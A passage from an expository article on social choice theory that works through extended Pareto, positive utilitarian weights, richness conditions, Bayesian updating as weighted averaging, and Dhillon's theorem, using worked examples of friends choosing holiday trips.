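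Suppose that Ana and Chloe decide to count equally as a pair. Their point moves from (0, 3/4) to (0, 1/2), and the other two pairs' points stay the same. The product of the ratios becomes 2 × 3/2 × 1 = 3. The next table shows the problem this creates for the party, using three choices. In each row, one friend is indifferent between the two lotteries, and so are the other two friends as a pair, so extended Pareto requires the party to be indifferent too. The last column shows what this means if the party values A at a and B at b.

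| Who is indifferent | One lottery | The other lottery | Condition on the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe, and the pair of Ana and Ben | 60% A, 40% B | 40% P, 60% N | 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.4 |
| Ana, and the pair of Ben and Chloe | 60% A, 40% N | 40% B, 60% N | 0.6a = 0.4b |
| Ben, and the pair of Ana and Chloe | 1/3 A, 2/3 B | 1/3 P, 2/3 N | a/3 + 2b/3 = 1/3 |

The conditions in the top two rows hold together only if a = 1/3 and b = 1/2. With those values, the lottery over A and B in the bottom row is worth 4/9 to the party, and the chance of P is worth 1/3. The party would strictly prefer the lottery over A and B, although Ben is indifferent and so are Ana and Chloe. This violates the rule, so no vN-M preference for the party obeys it.

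Each pair's preference, taken alone, ranks lotteries by a sum with positive weights and obeys strong Pareto. The conflict appears only when the party has to combine the pairs, and changing any one of the three ratios can remove it. Ana and Chloe could go back to 1 to 3, Ben could count for two thirds as much as Ana in their pair, or Chloe could count for half as much as Ben in theirs. Extended Pareto doesn't determine which ratio to change.

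### When everybody is on one line

The argument needed a proper triangle. If the three points lie on one line, the lines from each friend to the opposite pair all coincide, and their crossing settles nothing. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give a numerical example of what can then happen, and Ben, Dan and Chloe fit it if they travel without Ana. Dan is exactly halfway between the other two, so one number is enough to place each of them. That number can be the value of B, which is 0 for Ben, 1/2 for Dan and 1 for Chloe. Let their coalitions value B as follows:

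| Coalition | Value of B |
|---|---|
| Ben and Dan | 1/4 |
| Dan and Chloe | 3/4 |
| Ben and Chloe | 3/8 |
| Ben, Dan and Chloe | 7/16 |

However a coalition is split in two, its value for B lies strictly between the values of the two parts. For instance, all three together value B at 7/16, which lies between 3/8 for Ben and Chloe and 1/2 for Dan. The coalitions therefore obey extended Pareto. But Ben and Dan's joint value is exactly halfway between their individual values, which requires equal weights, and the same is true of Dan and Chloe. If weights were consistent across coalitions, Ben and Chloe would also have equal weights and would value B at 1/2. They actually value it at 3/8, which makes Ben's weight 5/3 of Chloe's.

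Each coalition still has positive weights of its own. For example, weights of 5 for Ben, 8 for Dan and 3 for Chloe produce the trio's 7/16. No single list of weights serves all the coalitions, but Harsanyi's theorem does not guarantee one.

Adding Ana back makes these rankings impossible. She is off the line, so she forms a proper triangle with any two of the others. Let b, c and d be the weights of Ben, Chloe and Dan when each is paired with Ana and her weight is 1. Ceva's condition for Ana, Ben and Dan requires the weights of Ben and Dan in their own pair to have the ratio b to d, and the same rule applies to the other two triangles that include Ana. The three bargains then require b = d, d = c and b = 5c/3, which no positive numbers satisfy. At least one of the bargains must be given up, even though Ana is indifferent between A and B, the two places Ben and Chloe disagree about.

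The proof for groups of any size uses outsiders in this way. Suppose the weights are 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben, 3 for Chloe and 4 for Dan, and that the formula holds for the pairs and for every three people who form a triangle. Ben, Chloe and Dan all lie on one line, so we bring in Ana to find the trio's point. The triangle of Ana, Ben and Dan has the point (4/7, 2/7), and the triangle of Ana, Chloe and Dan has the point (1/4, 5/8). The point for all four people lies on the line from (4/7, 2/7) to Chloe and on the line from (1/4, 5/8) to Ben, and these lines cross only at (0.4, 0.5). That point must also lie between Ana and the trio's point. The line from Ana through (0.4, 0.5) meets the line through Ben, Chloe and Dan at (4/9, 5/9), so this is the trio's point, and it is the average that weights 2, 3 and 4 give. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi repeat this reasoning by induction, crossing two lines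 to find the point for each larger coalition and adding an outsider whenever the coalition's members all lie on one line.

Richness is therefore a condition on the whole group. The preferences in many of its coalitions can lie on a line, as they do in every pair, provided that some member's preferences lie off it. The group can also satisfy richness if two members have identical preferences. Their pair has the same ranking whatever the ratio between their weights, but each of their weights can be compared with that of a third member whose preferences differ.

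Richness requires at least four outcomes. With only three (no trip, P and one other place), a normalised utility is a single number, so everyone is on one line. Richness is still much weaker than the conditions in earlier work. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi note that Baucells and Shapley need to link the whole group in a chain or tree in which every three consecutive members have linearly independent utilities, whereas richness needs only three such members anywhere in the group. Baucells and Samet also obtain one set of positive weights for a group and its coalitions, but they assume independent prospects, which for three or more people implies both richness and minimal agreement. Both earlier papers are more general in one respect, because they let some coalitions leave options unranked.

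Minimal agreement is more fragile than richness. Adding a member never breaks richness, but adding one whose preferences are exactly opposite to an existing member's breaks minimal agreement, however large the group.

### The same theorem about beliefs

The proof of the second step applies to any rule that gives a point to every finite set of objects, whether or not the objects are people. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use it for beliefs by replacing the members with events, exactly one of which occurs, and the utilities with lists of probabilities.

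Suppose a doctor is considering three possible diseases, and a test has three possible results. Each result would lead her to certain probabilities for the diseases. Sometimes she learns only that the result was one of two, perhaps because a label is smudged. Strict weighted averaging then requires her belief to lie strictly between the two beliefs that the separate results would have produced. If the three beliefs do not lie on a line, the theorem gives each result a positive weight. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights behave as the prior probabilities of the results, and the formula for λ turns into a familiar rule of probability. For disjoint sets of results S and T and a disease ω,

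$$P(\omega \mid S \cup T) = P(S \mid S \cup T)\,P(\omega \mid S) + P(T \mid S \cup T)\,P(\omega \mid T).$$

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the doctor would act as if the results had probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 before the test. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that with finitely many events, a rich way of forming beliefs agrees with Bayes' rule exactly when it satisfies strict weighted averaging.

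Richness matters here for the same reason as before. If the only question is whether it will rain, a belief is a single number, so all beliefs lie on a line. Suppose a forecaster has three possible signals, which would separately lead to probabilities of rain of 0, 1/2 and 1. The forecaster forms beliefs from sets of signals using the same numbers as Ben, Dan and Chloe. These beliefs always lie between those that the separate signals would give, but no prior probabilities for the signals could have produced all of these beliefs. The economists Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv had already found an example with two states in which averaging does not guarantee Bayesian updating. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's theorem identifies the missing condition.

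We can also attach preferences to the events. For example, a traveller may not know whether the weather will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and would rank holiday lotteries differently in each case. For each set of these weather states, she has a ranking she would adopt if she learned that the weather would be one of them. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that if these rankings satisfy extended Pareto, minimal agreement and a form of richness, she maximises expected utility, with a probability for each state and a utility that may vary with the state.

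Her rankings do not justify reading the weight of rain as her probability of rain, because she would rank everything the same way if rain were twice as likely relative to the other states and all her utilities in rain were half as large. To separate probability from utility, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also assume that there are two lotteries, one better than the other, and that the value of each to her is the same in every state. A group's weights depend on the choice of utility scales in the same way.

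Deriving such weights from averaging is an older idea. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) considered a physician who makes a prognosis from a database of past patients. Their main axiom, concatenation, requires the belief based on two combined databases to lie strictly between the beliefs based on each. They also assume that the order of the cases is irrelevant and that the beliefs do not all lie on one line. Together, these assumptions imply that every past case has a positive weight, again unique up to a common factor, and that the physician's belief is the weighted average of the beliefs that each case would induce on its own. They interpret the weight as the similarity between the past patient and the present one. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's proof largely follows that of Billot, Gilboa and colleagues.

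Billot and colleagues restate concatenation as a condition on preferences. If someone who maximises expected payoff finds act a at least as good as act b given each of two databases, they must also find it at least as good given both together, and must strictly prefer it if they do so given either database alone. This is extended Pareto with databases in place of coalitions. The match is imperfect because a database can contain several copies of one case, while Ben can belong to a coalition only once. Two databases can therefore have cases in common, and the joint database counts those cases twice. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Wang 2019), a comment on the original article, extends the proof to situations in which different cases induce the same belief. Such cases correspond to members with identical preferences.

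It is not always sensible to require that beliefs average. Billot and colleagues expect averaging to fail when someone estimates the bias of a coin from past tosses and then predicts several future ones. After a long record of only heads, the estimate is that the coin always lands heads, so the prediction for the next two tosses is two heads. A record of only tails leads to a prediction of two tails. If two such records of equal length are pooled, the estimate is a fair coin, with an even chance that the next two tosses differ. Each record alone gave that event zero probability, so no average of the two beliefs could give it a positive one. They also doubt the axiom when the physician learns from the data which past cases are similar. In a group, this would correspond to members whose weights depend on who else has joined.

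Gilboa and Schmeidler (2003), in *Inductive Inference*, worked with rankings instead of probabilities. A predictor ranks what might happen by plausibility, given a memory of past cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2002), in *Cognitive Foundations of Probability*, state the central condition, the combination axiom. Let I and J be memories, and I + J the memory that contains the cases of both. Then

$$x \succsim_I y \;\text{ and }\; x \succsim_J y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succsim_{I+J} y,$$

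and the conclusion is strict if the ranking given I is strict. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi identify this with extended Pareto. The identification is right about the form of the axiom, although memories, like databases, may repeat a case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's result also ranks possibilities by a sum. Each past case c lends a degree of support v(x, c) to each possibility x, and the predictor finds x at least as plausible as y exactly when x has at least as much total support. Instead of using lotteries or expected utility, they assume that enough repetitions of one memory can outweigh any other memory, and that for every four possibilities and every strict order of them, some memory produces that order. One of their applications is maximum likelihood, where x and y are theories and v(x, c) is the logarithm of the probability of case c under theory x. If one theory fits each of two separate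 data sets better than another theory does, it also fits the combined data better, because the logarithms add.

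## Does a positive weight rule out dictators and ignored members?

Extended Pareto guarantees every member a positive weight only because of its strict clause. Without that clause, a coalition may ignore some of its members. For example, every coalition containing Ben could rank lotteries exactly as he does, while the coalition of Ana and Chloe gives them weights 1 and 3.

| Coalition | Value of A | Value of B |
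|---|---|---|
| Any coalition with Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0 | 3/4 |
| Ana alone | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe alone | 0 | 1 |

These rankings obey weak extended Pareto. When two coalitions with no common member join, at most one of them contains Ben. If one contains him, the union copies that coalition's ranking, so it can't reject anything that both coalitions accept. If neither does, the union is Ana and Chloe, who use an ordinary weighted average. The strict clause fails for Ana and Ben because their pair copies Ben's ranking.

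Here Ben ranks above Ana and Chloe, who share a rank. If Ana also ranked above Chloe, every coalition would have a dictator. Ben would decide in the four coalitions he belongs to, Ana would decide in those that include her but not Ben, and Chloe would decide only in the coalition where she is alone.

### Ranks combined with weights

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that, under a condition they call strong richness, weak extended Pareto allows only rules of this kind. Each member has a rank and a positive weight. If M(S) is the set of the highest-ranked members of a coalition S, then

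$$\hat{u}_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in M(S)} w(i)\,\hat{u}_i}{\sum_{i \in M(S)} w(i)}.$$

Everyone in S below the top rank drops out of the formula, even though their weights are positive. If all members share one rank, the formula is the same as under the full rule.

The theorem requires every coalition, not just every member, to prefer P to N. The strict clause of extended Pareto guarantees this. Under weak extended Pareto, which drops that clause, a coalition could be indifferent between all lotteries whatever its members preferred.

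Strong richness requires that each member i has two others, j and k, such that the normalised utilities of the three do not lie on a line. The pair of i and j must also have a ranking that differs from both members' own rankings, and so must the pair of i and k. Since each pair's ranking is a compromise, all three members must have the same rank. Hamze Bajgiran (2019), in *Essays on Decision Theory*, explains that the weights within each rank need three utilities that do not lie on a line, for the same reason that the weights of a whole group did.

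Two ranks therefore require at least six people. Three adults and three children are enough if the adults' points form a triangle, the children's points form another, and a coalition consults its children only when it has no adults. The adults' weights are unique up to a common factor, and so are the children's, but nothing determines the ratio of an adult's weight to a child's. The theorem doesn't apply to the three friends because there are too few of them, so their case rests on the direct check of their coalitions.

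The ranks form an order because members cannot prevail over one another in a circle. Suppose that, in pairs, Ben prevails over Ana, Chloe over Ben, and Ana over Chloe. The pair of Ana and Ben then has Ben's point, so the party of three must lie on the side of the triangle between Ben and Chloe. The other two ways of splitting the party put it on the side between Chloe and Ana and on the side between Ana and Ben. No point lies on all three sides, so the circle is impossible.

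A cycle is possible when the members' preferences lie on a line. Let Ben prevail over Dan, Dan over Chloe, and Chloe over Ben, and let the trio rank lotteries as Dan does. The value of B is 0 for Ben, 1/2 for Dan and 1 for Chloe. However the trio is split in two, its value of 1/2 lies between the values of the two parts or equals one of them. Weak extended Pareto therefore holds, but no ranking of the three members matches who prevails in each pair.

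In the version of the theorem about beliefs, the lower ranks are events that had probability zero. Suppose the doctor's machine can also return three error codes that she thought impossible. If she learns only that it returned either an ordinary result or an error code, she reasons as if it were the ordinary result. If she learns that it returned one of two error codes, she still has a belief, determined by the codes' weights. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that under strong richness, a way of forming beliefs satisfies weighted averaging exactly when it follows Bayes' rule, extended to give conditional probabilities even after events of probability zero. Such a ranking is sensible for events that almost certainly won't happen, but it is harder to defend for people, because a low-ranked member of a party goes on the same trip as everyone else.

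### When similar members must share a rank

Ranks can disappear even without the strict clause if the rule covers a continuous range of possible members. We can describe each possible member by a list of numbers, such as their age and income, or the values they give to A and B. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call a rule continuous if replacing one member of a coalition with a very similar one changes the coalition's normalised utility only slightly.

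Suppose the possible members fill the triangle between Ana, Ben and Chloe, and everyone who values A at 0.9 or more belongs to a higher rank. If a person at (0.9, 0) forms a pair with Chloe, that person alone determines the pair's preference, so the pair values B at 0. A person at (0.899, 0) has the same rank as Chloe, and if their weights are equal, that pair values B at 0.5. Replacing the first person with the second, who values A only 0.001 less, therefore moves the pair's value for B by half the distance from N to P.

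Under strong richness, the general argument is much the same. Each member has a partner of the same rank with a different utility, and the pair's joint point lies strictly between their individual points. If someone almost identical to the member had a different rank, that person's joint point with the same partner would lie at one end of the segment connecting their individual points. This jump would violate continuity, so everybody close enough to a given member shares that member's rank. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that the weights also vary continuously.

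Suppose the set of possible members is convex, meaning that it contains everyone on the straight line between any two of them. Then the rank cannot change along that line, so all members share one rank and nobody is ignored. If the possible members instead fall into separate clusters, such as people under 12 and people over 18, there can be two ranks.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi state this last result for rules that satisfy ordinary richness, but that condition is too weak. Suppose seniority runs from 0 to 1, a member of seniority s values A at s and B at s², and each coalition copies its most senior member. The set of possible members is convex, their points lie on a curve instead of a line, and the rule obeys weak extended Pareto, yet every coalition has a dictator. The rule is also continuous, because when one member overtakes another in seniority, their preferences are almost the same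 and the change of dictator makes hardly any difference. The result is correct under strong richness, which excludes this rule because no pair in it ever compromises.

None of this protects Ana and Chloe from being ignored if the three friends are the only possible members. No two of them are arbitrarily similar, so continuity doesn't constrain their coalitions. For a fixed finite group, the strict clause has to guarantee the positive weights.

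### When the group's ranking is also one member's

Under the full rule, all the weights in the group's sum are positive. If prospects are also independent, no member's ranking can be the same as the group's. For any two members i and j, there are two lotteries between which i has a strict preference and everyone else, including j, is indifferent. By strong Pareto, the group shares i's strict preference, so its ranking differs from j's.

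If utilities are linearly dependent, the two rankings may coincide. Set every utility of N to zero, and suppose j is not indifferent to everything. The group ranks lotteries as j does exactly when its weighted sum is a positive multiple of $u_j$. Moving j's own term to the other side gives the condition

$$\sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,u_i = c\,u_j, \qquad c > -a_j.$$

So the weighted sum of the other members' utilities must be a multiple of j's utility. Together, the other members may agree with j, cancel each other out, or oppose j with too little weight to outweigh j.

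Dan illustrates joint agreement. Ben's and Chloe's utilities add up to twice Dan's, so if Ben and Chloe have equal weights, the trio of Ben, Chloe and Dan ranks every lottery as Dan does. This holds whatever Dan's weight is, even if it is a thousandth of theirs. Dan has no special power over the trio. He happens to want the compromise that Ben and Chloe would reach without him, and if Ben came to like B better, the trio's ranking would move away from Dan's. A dictator in the sense of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem would prevail whatever the others came to want.

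Under minimal agreement, all members prefer P to N, so the others' weighted sum is higher for P than for N. Since j also prefers P, c must be positive, and joint agreement is the only possibility. In the picture with masses at the members' points, the group ranks lotteries as j does exactly when j's point is the centre of mass of everybody else. Ben's point is a corner of the triangle, and no positive masses at Ana's and Chloe's points have their centre there, so the group can't rank lotteries as Ben does. In general, a member with an extreme preference can match the group only if everyone else has the same preference.

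### Winning against everyone else

If a dictator must match the group's preference on every comparison, a member who is indifferent between even one pair of options is not a dictator when someone else breaks the tie. Under a looser definition, a dictator is a member whose strict preference the group follows even when all the others strictly prefer the opposite. A dictatorial group is a set of members who have this power when they agree.

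Pareto indifference and weak Pareto do not exclude such dictators, because both permit a group to copy one person. Independent prospects and the strict clause of strong Pareto together do exclude them. Let D be any set of members short of the whole group. Because the utilities are linearly independent, we can find two lotteries x and y such that, up to a common scale, each member of D prefers y by a small amount ε and everyone else prefers x by 1. The group's difference in favour of x is then

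$$\sum_{i \notin D} a_i - \varepsilon \sum_{i \in D} a_i,$$

which is positive once ε is small enough. Even a group of all members but one, in complete agreement, can lose to the person left out.

The strict clause of strong Pareto is sufficient here, because the other half follows from it. If everyone is indifferent between lotteries x and y, linear independence lets us improve x very slightly for everyone at once. (If x leaves no room for the change, we first mix both lotteries with a third.) The strict clause makes the group prefer the improved lottery to y, however slight the improvement, so by continuity the group finds x at least as good as y. The same argument with x and y swapped shows that the group finds y at least as good as x, so it is indifferent.

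To see how small ε must be, suppose that Ben's weight on the scale from N to P is 0.999, and that Ana and Chloe have 0.0005 each. The party must choose between a 50% chance of P and a chance q of a trip to A, with no trip otherwise. All three value the first lottery at 0.5. Ben values the second at q, while Ana and Chloe value it at 0.

| Chance of A | Ben's gain from choosing A | Party's value of the chance of A | Party chooses |
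|---|---|---|---|
| 50.04% | 0.0004 | 0.4999 | P, against Ben |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 0.5005 | A, with Ben |

In the lower row, Ben's gain is equivalent to raising his chance of the best trip by 0.1 percentage points. In exchange, Ana and Chloe each lose a 50% chance of the only trip that Ana values at all. Ben is still not a dictator by either definition, and the rankings fully obey extended Pareto. Positive weights for Ana and Chloe guarantee only that they break Ben's ties and win some conflicts in which he has very little at stake.

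### Opposed members and indifferent members

Suppose Ben forms a pair with Eva, whose preferences are exactly the reverse of his. Her utility is −1 for P, −1 for A, and 0 for B and N. If Ben's weight is 2 and Eva's is 1, the pair's utility is

$$2u_{\text{Ben}} + u_{\text{Eva}} = 2u_{\text{Ben}} - u_{\text{Ben}} = u_{\text{Ben}},$$

and Ben wins every time. Extended Pareto has no objection. The two of them never both find one lottery at least as good as another unless both are indifferent, so the rule asks only that the pair be indifferent in those cases. With weights of 1 and 2 Eva would always win, and with equal weights the pair would be indifferent between all lotteries.

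Eva always loses to Ben when the two choose alone, so her weight has no visible effect there, but it can change the outcome when others join them. Suppose Chloe joins with weight 1.5. Without Eva, Ben and Chloe give A a total of 2 and B a total of 1.5, so they go to A. Adding Eva lowers A's total to 1, so all three go to B, which she prefers.

The most extreme case arises when one member's utility is the negative of the sum of all the others'. Let Fay join the original three friends, with utility −3 for P, −1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for N. The four utilities add up to zero for every outcome, so adding the same number k to everybody's weight changes nothing:

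$$\sum_i (a_i + k)\,u_i = \sum_i a_i\,u_i + k \sum_i u_i = \sum_i a_i\,u_i.$$

We can therefore start with any weights, including negative ones, and make them all positive by choosing a large enough k. So any ranking that a weighted sum of the utilities represents can also be represented with positive weights. In this example, that includes every vN-M preference over the four outcomes, because weighted sums of the three friends' utilities can represent all of them.

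| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Fay | The party of four ranks lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | exactly as Ben does |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | exactly as Ben does, in reverse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all as equally good |

For this party, a report that all the weights are positive gives no information. For the same reason, the strict clause of strong Pareto never applies. If all four members find x at least as good as y, their differences in utility are zero or above and add up to zero, so all four are indifferent.

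Extended Pareto is stronger than this, because it also covers the coalitions without Fay. The three friends satisfy minimal agreement and richness, so one set of weights works for the three together and for each pair of them. If those weights are equal, the three friends together have the opposite preferences to Fay. The party of four must then rank lotteries as the three friends do, or as Fay does, or be indifferent to everything, so it can no longer copy Ben's ranking or reverse it. Fay's weight determines which of the three cases holds. Whether she ought to have a weight at all is an ethical question that the rule does not settle.

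The case of a member who is indifferent between all lotteries is simpler. Their utility is constant, so their weight can be a million, zero or −5 without changing any ranking. They can therefore be given a positive weight, but it gives them no influence. If everyone except Ben is indifferent between all lotteries, strong Pareto even requires the group to share Ben's preferences, and this overrides nobody else's. Minimal agreement excludes such members, along with Eva and Fay, and so guarantees that everyone gets their way in at least one comparison, the one between P and N.

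### A single Pareto-optimal choice may need a zero weight

In welfare economics, an option is Pareto optimal if no other available option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that some Pareto-optimal options maximise a weighted sum of utilities only if somebody's weight is zero. This can seem to contradict the claim that extended Pareto requires a positive weight for every member.

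For example, suppose Ben and Chloe are dividing up something that gives Ben a utility b between 0 and 1, and can give Chloe anything from 0 up to

$$1 + \sqrt{1 - b^2}.$$

The division that gives each of them 1 is Pareto optimal, since Ben can't have more than 1, and Chloe can have more than 1 only if Ben has less. If Ben gives up 0.02, Chloe gains about 0.2, and if he gives up only 0.0002, she gains about 0.02. Her gain per unit of his loss grows without limit as his loss shrinks, so if Chloe has any positive weight, some small loss to Ben raises the weighted sum. The division therefore maximizes the weighted sum only if Chloe's weight is zero, and then it ties with divisions that give Ben 1 and Chloe less, which are not Pareto optimal.

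Che and colleagues solve the problem by maximising in rounds. In the example, the first round gives all the weight to Ben and keeps every division in which he has 1. The second round gives both people positive weights and picks the remaining division that is best for Chloe. They prove that when the available combinations of utilities form a closed convex set, a combination is Pareto optimal exactly when it remains after the last round of some procedure of this kind. The procedure needs at most as many rounds as there are people. No weight may be negative in any round, and every weight must be positive in the last one.

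An older approach takes limits of positive weights. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal combination is a limit of combinations that maximise sums with positive weights. With two people, every such limit is Pareto optimal, but with three, a limit may not be. Che and colleagues give an example where the limit gives the third person nothing, although another available combination gives that person 1 without making the other two worse off.

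The examples don't conflict with the theorem about positive weights, because the theorem concerns a ranking of all lotteries and the examples concern a single choice. A group with a vN-M preference and positive weights would choose a different division. A group that went through the rounds would also have a ranking, but not a vN-M preference. Suppose the pair of Ana and Ben follows Ben's preferences and consults Ana only when he is indifferent. The pair prefers P to A, because Ben is indifferent between them and Ana prefers P. It prefers A to N, because Ben does. Continuity then requires some mixture of P and N to be better than A. But every mixture of P and N gives Ben less than A does, so the pair prefers A to all of them.

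If every coalition in the party followed its highest-ranked member and broke ties by going down the ranks, their rankings would obey extended Pareto, including the strict clause. When two coalitions join, the highest-ranked member who isn't indifferent was already the highest-ranked such member in one of them, so the union agrees with that coalition. As the highest-ranked member of the party, Ben would then decide every question on which he had even a faint preference. Continuity rules this out because it requires the group to trade his faint preferences against the strong preferences of others.

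*“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2024), the published version of Che and colleagues' work, shows that rankings of this kind satisfy the standard axioms for weighted sums, except that a weaker axiom replaces continuity. It also describes Pareto optima with one round of weights, all positive, if the weights may be hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Chloe could have such a weight, and her preference would then decide the ranking when Ben is indifferent but never outweigh a preference of his.

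The example of Ben and Chloe depends on its curved boundary. In the *Supplement to “‘Near’ Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima”* (2024), Che and colleagues prove that if the available combinations of utilities form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, then every Pareto optimum maximises a sum with ordinary positive weights. Lotteries over finitely many outcomes always produce such a shape, provided that all of them are available. If the trip to P is fully booked, for instance, going to A for certain is Pareto optimal for the three friends, and it maximises the sum with weights of 2 for Ben and 1 each for Ana and Chloe. It also maximises the sum with weights of 999, 1 and 1, and a party that copies Ben would choose it too, so the choice of A is very weak evidence about how much Ana and Chloe count.

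## Can a person's weight depend on what others want?

So far, the weights apply to a single profile of preferences. A group that travels together every year needs a rule that turns any profile into a group ranking, because its members' tastes may change. Suppose Ana changes her mind about A while Ben and Chloe keep their preferences. Can the ratio between Ben's weight and Chloe's change?

### What strong Pareto permits

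If the rule obeys strong Pareto at every profile, the cone argument applies to each profile separately. Writing $R_i$ for member i's preference, the group ranks lotteries by

$$\sum_i \lambda_i(R_1, \dots, R_n)\,u_i(x), \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

Each person's weight is positive, but it may depend on the whole profile, including what others want. Dhillon (1998) starts from this many-profile form of Harsanyi's theorem in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*. The only restriction this form adds is on how weights respond to a change of units. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change his preference, so his weight must fall to a tenth of what it was, and nobody else's weight may change.

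Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give two examples of what this freedom allows. A rule might give almost no weight to anyone who prefers a particular option over another, because that preference is considered a sign of bad taste. Or it might protect minorities by giving extra weight to a person whose preferences differ strongly from everyone else's.

A minority rule for the three friends gives each friend weight 1 on the scale from N to P, or weight 2 if that friend is the only one who prefers A to B or the only one who prefers B to A. At first Ana is indifferent between A and B, so Ben and Chloe each have a preference that nobody shares. Then Ana comes to value A at 0.5.

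| Ana's values for A and B | Weights of Ana, Ben, Chloe | Party's total for A | Party's total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Ana has moved towards A, and as a result the party has moved from indifference to preferring B. Someone who wants to protect minorities could defend this, since Chloe now faces two opponents instead of one. The change is also consistent with strong Pareto, because the weights in both rows are positive.

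This rule does violate extended Pareto, provided that a coalition's ranking depends only on its own members' preferences. In the top row, Ana and the party are both indifferent between A and B, so Ben and Chloe as a pair must be indifferent too, because if the pair strictly preferred either place, the party would have to as well. Ben's and Chloe's preferences are the same in the second row, so the pair is still indifferent. Ana now prefers A, so the party must prefer A, but the rule sends it to B.

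The rule about bad taste is consistent with extended Pareto. Suppose every coalition gives weight 0.01 to each member who prefers A to B and weight 1 to everyone else, then adds up the weighted utilities. If a coalition is split into two parts, its total is the sum of their totals, so extended Pareto holds. Ben's weight is a hundredth of Chloe's because of what he wants, and it would be the same whatever Ana wanted.

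### Dhillon's theorem

Dhillon's theorem was meant to show that this is the general pattern, in which a person's weight may depend on that person's own preference and on nobody else's. Her setting gives each coalition its own rule, which takes the preferences of its members and returns a ranking. She then requires extended Pareto whenever the whole society splits into two coalitions. Part (A) of the theorem states that a rule satisfies this requirement exactly when it ranks lotteries by

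$$U(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)}{F_i(u_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is a positive number that depends on who i is and on i's own utility. If i's utilities all double, so does $F_i$, and adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged. The fraction therefore depends only on the preference, apart from a constant that affects no comparison. In effect, $F_i$ chooses the unit in which the group measures i's utility. Part (B) states that the functions $F_i$ are unique up to a common positive factor.

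The theorem requires at least four outcomes, at least four people, and a profile of dimension above two. The dimension is the number of linearly independent, non-constant utilities. With N set to zero, Ana, Ben and Chloe have three independent utilities, so any profile that contains them has dimension above two. In the working paper, Dhillon calls dimension two the only problematic case.

Dhillon also assumes what she calls individualism, which says that a coalition is indifferent between all lotteries if all its members are. When extended Pareto covers every coalition, this follows from strong Pareto. Dhillon has to assume it because her axiom applies only to splits of the whole society. Individualism justifies her reading of a coalition's ranking as the one society would have if everyone outside the coalition were indifferent. The outsiders as a group would then be indifferent too, so extended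 Pareto would make society agree with the coalition.

### From ratios to weights

The proof begins with pairs. If i has utility u, j has utility v, and the two are linearly independent, then the pair's ranking fixes the ratio of their weights. Call it

$$g_{ij}(u, v) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j}.$$

Now add a third person k, whose utility w is independent of the other two. Splitting the trio into the pair and k gives

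$$U = \alpha\,(\lambda_i u + \lambda_j v) + \beta w, \qquad \alpha, \beta > 0.$$

Independence means that only one set of coefficients fits the trio's ranking, up to a common factor. The coefficients of u and v are $\alpha\lambda_i$ and $\alpha\lambda_j$, and their ratio is still $g_{ij}(u, v)$. Replacing w with another preference may change α and β, but it can't change this ratio, whereas under the minority rule it could.

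The trio has one set of weights, so the ratios around it cancel as they did for a fixed profile:

$$g_{ij}(u, v)\;g_{jk}(v, w)\;g_{ki}(w, u) = 1.$$

For a fixed profile, Ben, Dan and Chloe escaped this condition because they were on one line and travelled without Ana. A rule for many profiles closes the loophole. Even if Ana currently agrees with Dan about everything, there is another profile in which she has her old preferences and is off the line. The three pairs have the same members with the same preferences there, so their ratios are the same too. Each ratio now has to agree with a route through Ana:

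$$g_{BD} = g_{BA}\,g_{AD}, \qquad g_{DC} = g_{DA}\,g_{AC}, \qquad g_{CB} = g_{CA}\,g_{AB}.$$

Multiplying these equations, every ratio on the right meets its own inverse, so the product is 1. Richness required an actual member whose preferences were off the line. Here it is enough that somebody could have such preferences. (Dhillon's own argument does without a fourth person, by trying out substitute preferences for the three people themselves.)

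To turn ratios into weights, choose a reference, for instance Ana with her original utility a. Let

$$F_i(u) = g_{\text{Ana},\,i}(a, u).$$

Going from i to j by way of Ana then gives

$$g_{ij}(u, v) = g_{i,\,\text{Ana}}(u, a)\;g_{\text{Ana},\,j}(a, v) = \frac{F_j(v)}{F_i(u)}.$$

The quantity splits into one factor for each of the two people, though it seemed to depend on their preferences jointly. The weight of i is $1/F_i(u)$, which is how much i counts when Ana counts for 1.

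Suppose that, relative to Ana, Chloe counts for 3 and Ben counts for 2, but Ben would count for 5 if he came to value A at 0.8 and B at 0.4. Ben's weight is then 2/3 of Chloe's now and would be 5/3 of hers after the change. The move from 2 to 5 does not by itself mean that Ben matters more, because both numbers depend on the scale from N to P. But Dan's tastes have no effect on the ratio between Ben's weight and Chloe's, whatever scale is used.

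If Ben had exactly Ana's preferences, their pair's ranking would not determine the ratio of their weights, so Dhillon compares each of them with a go-between, a third person whose utility is independent of theirs. She also uses a go-between to compare Ben with himself under two different preferences. Much of her proof shows that the choice of go-between makes no difference. The rest extends the formula to larger coalitions and to linearly dependent utilities, largely by adding people with independent preferences, splitting the enlarged coalition in different ways and comparing the results.

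### The counterexample

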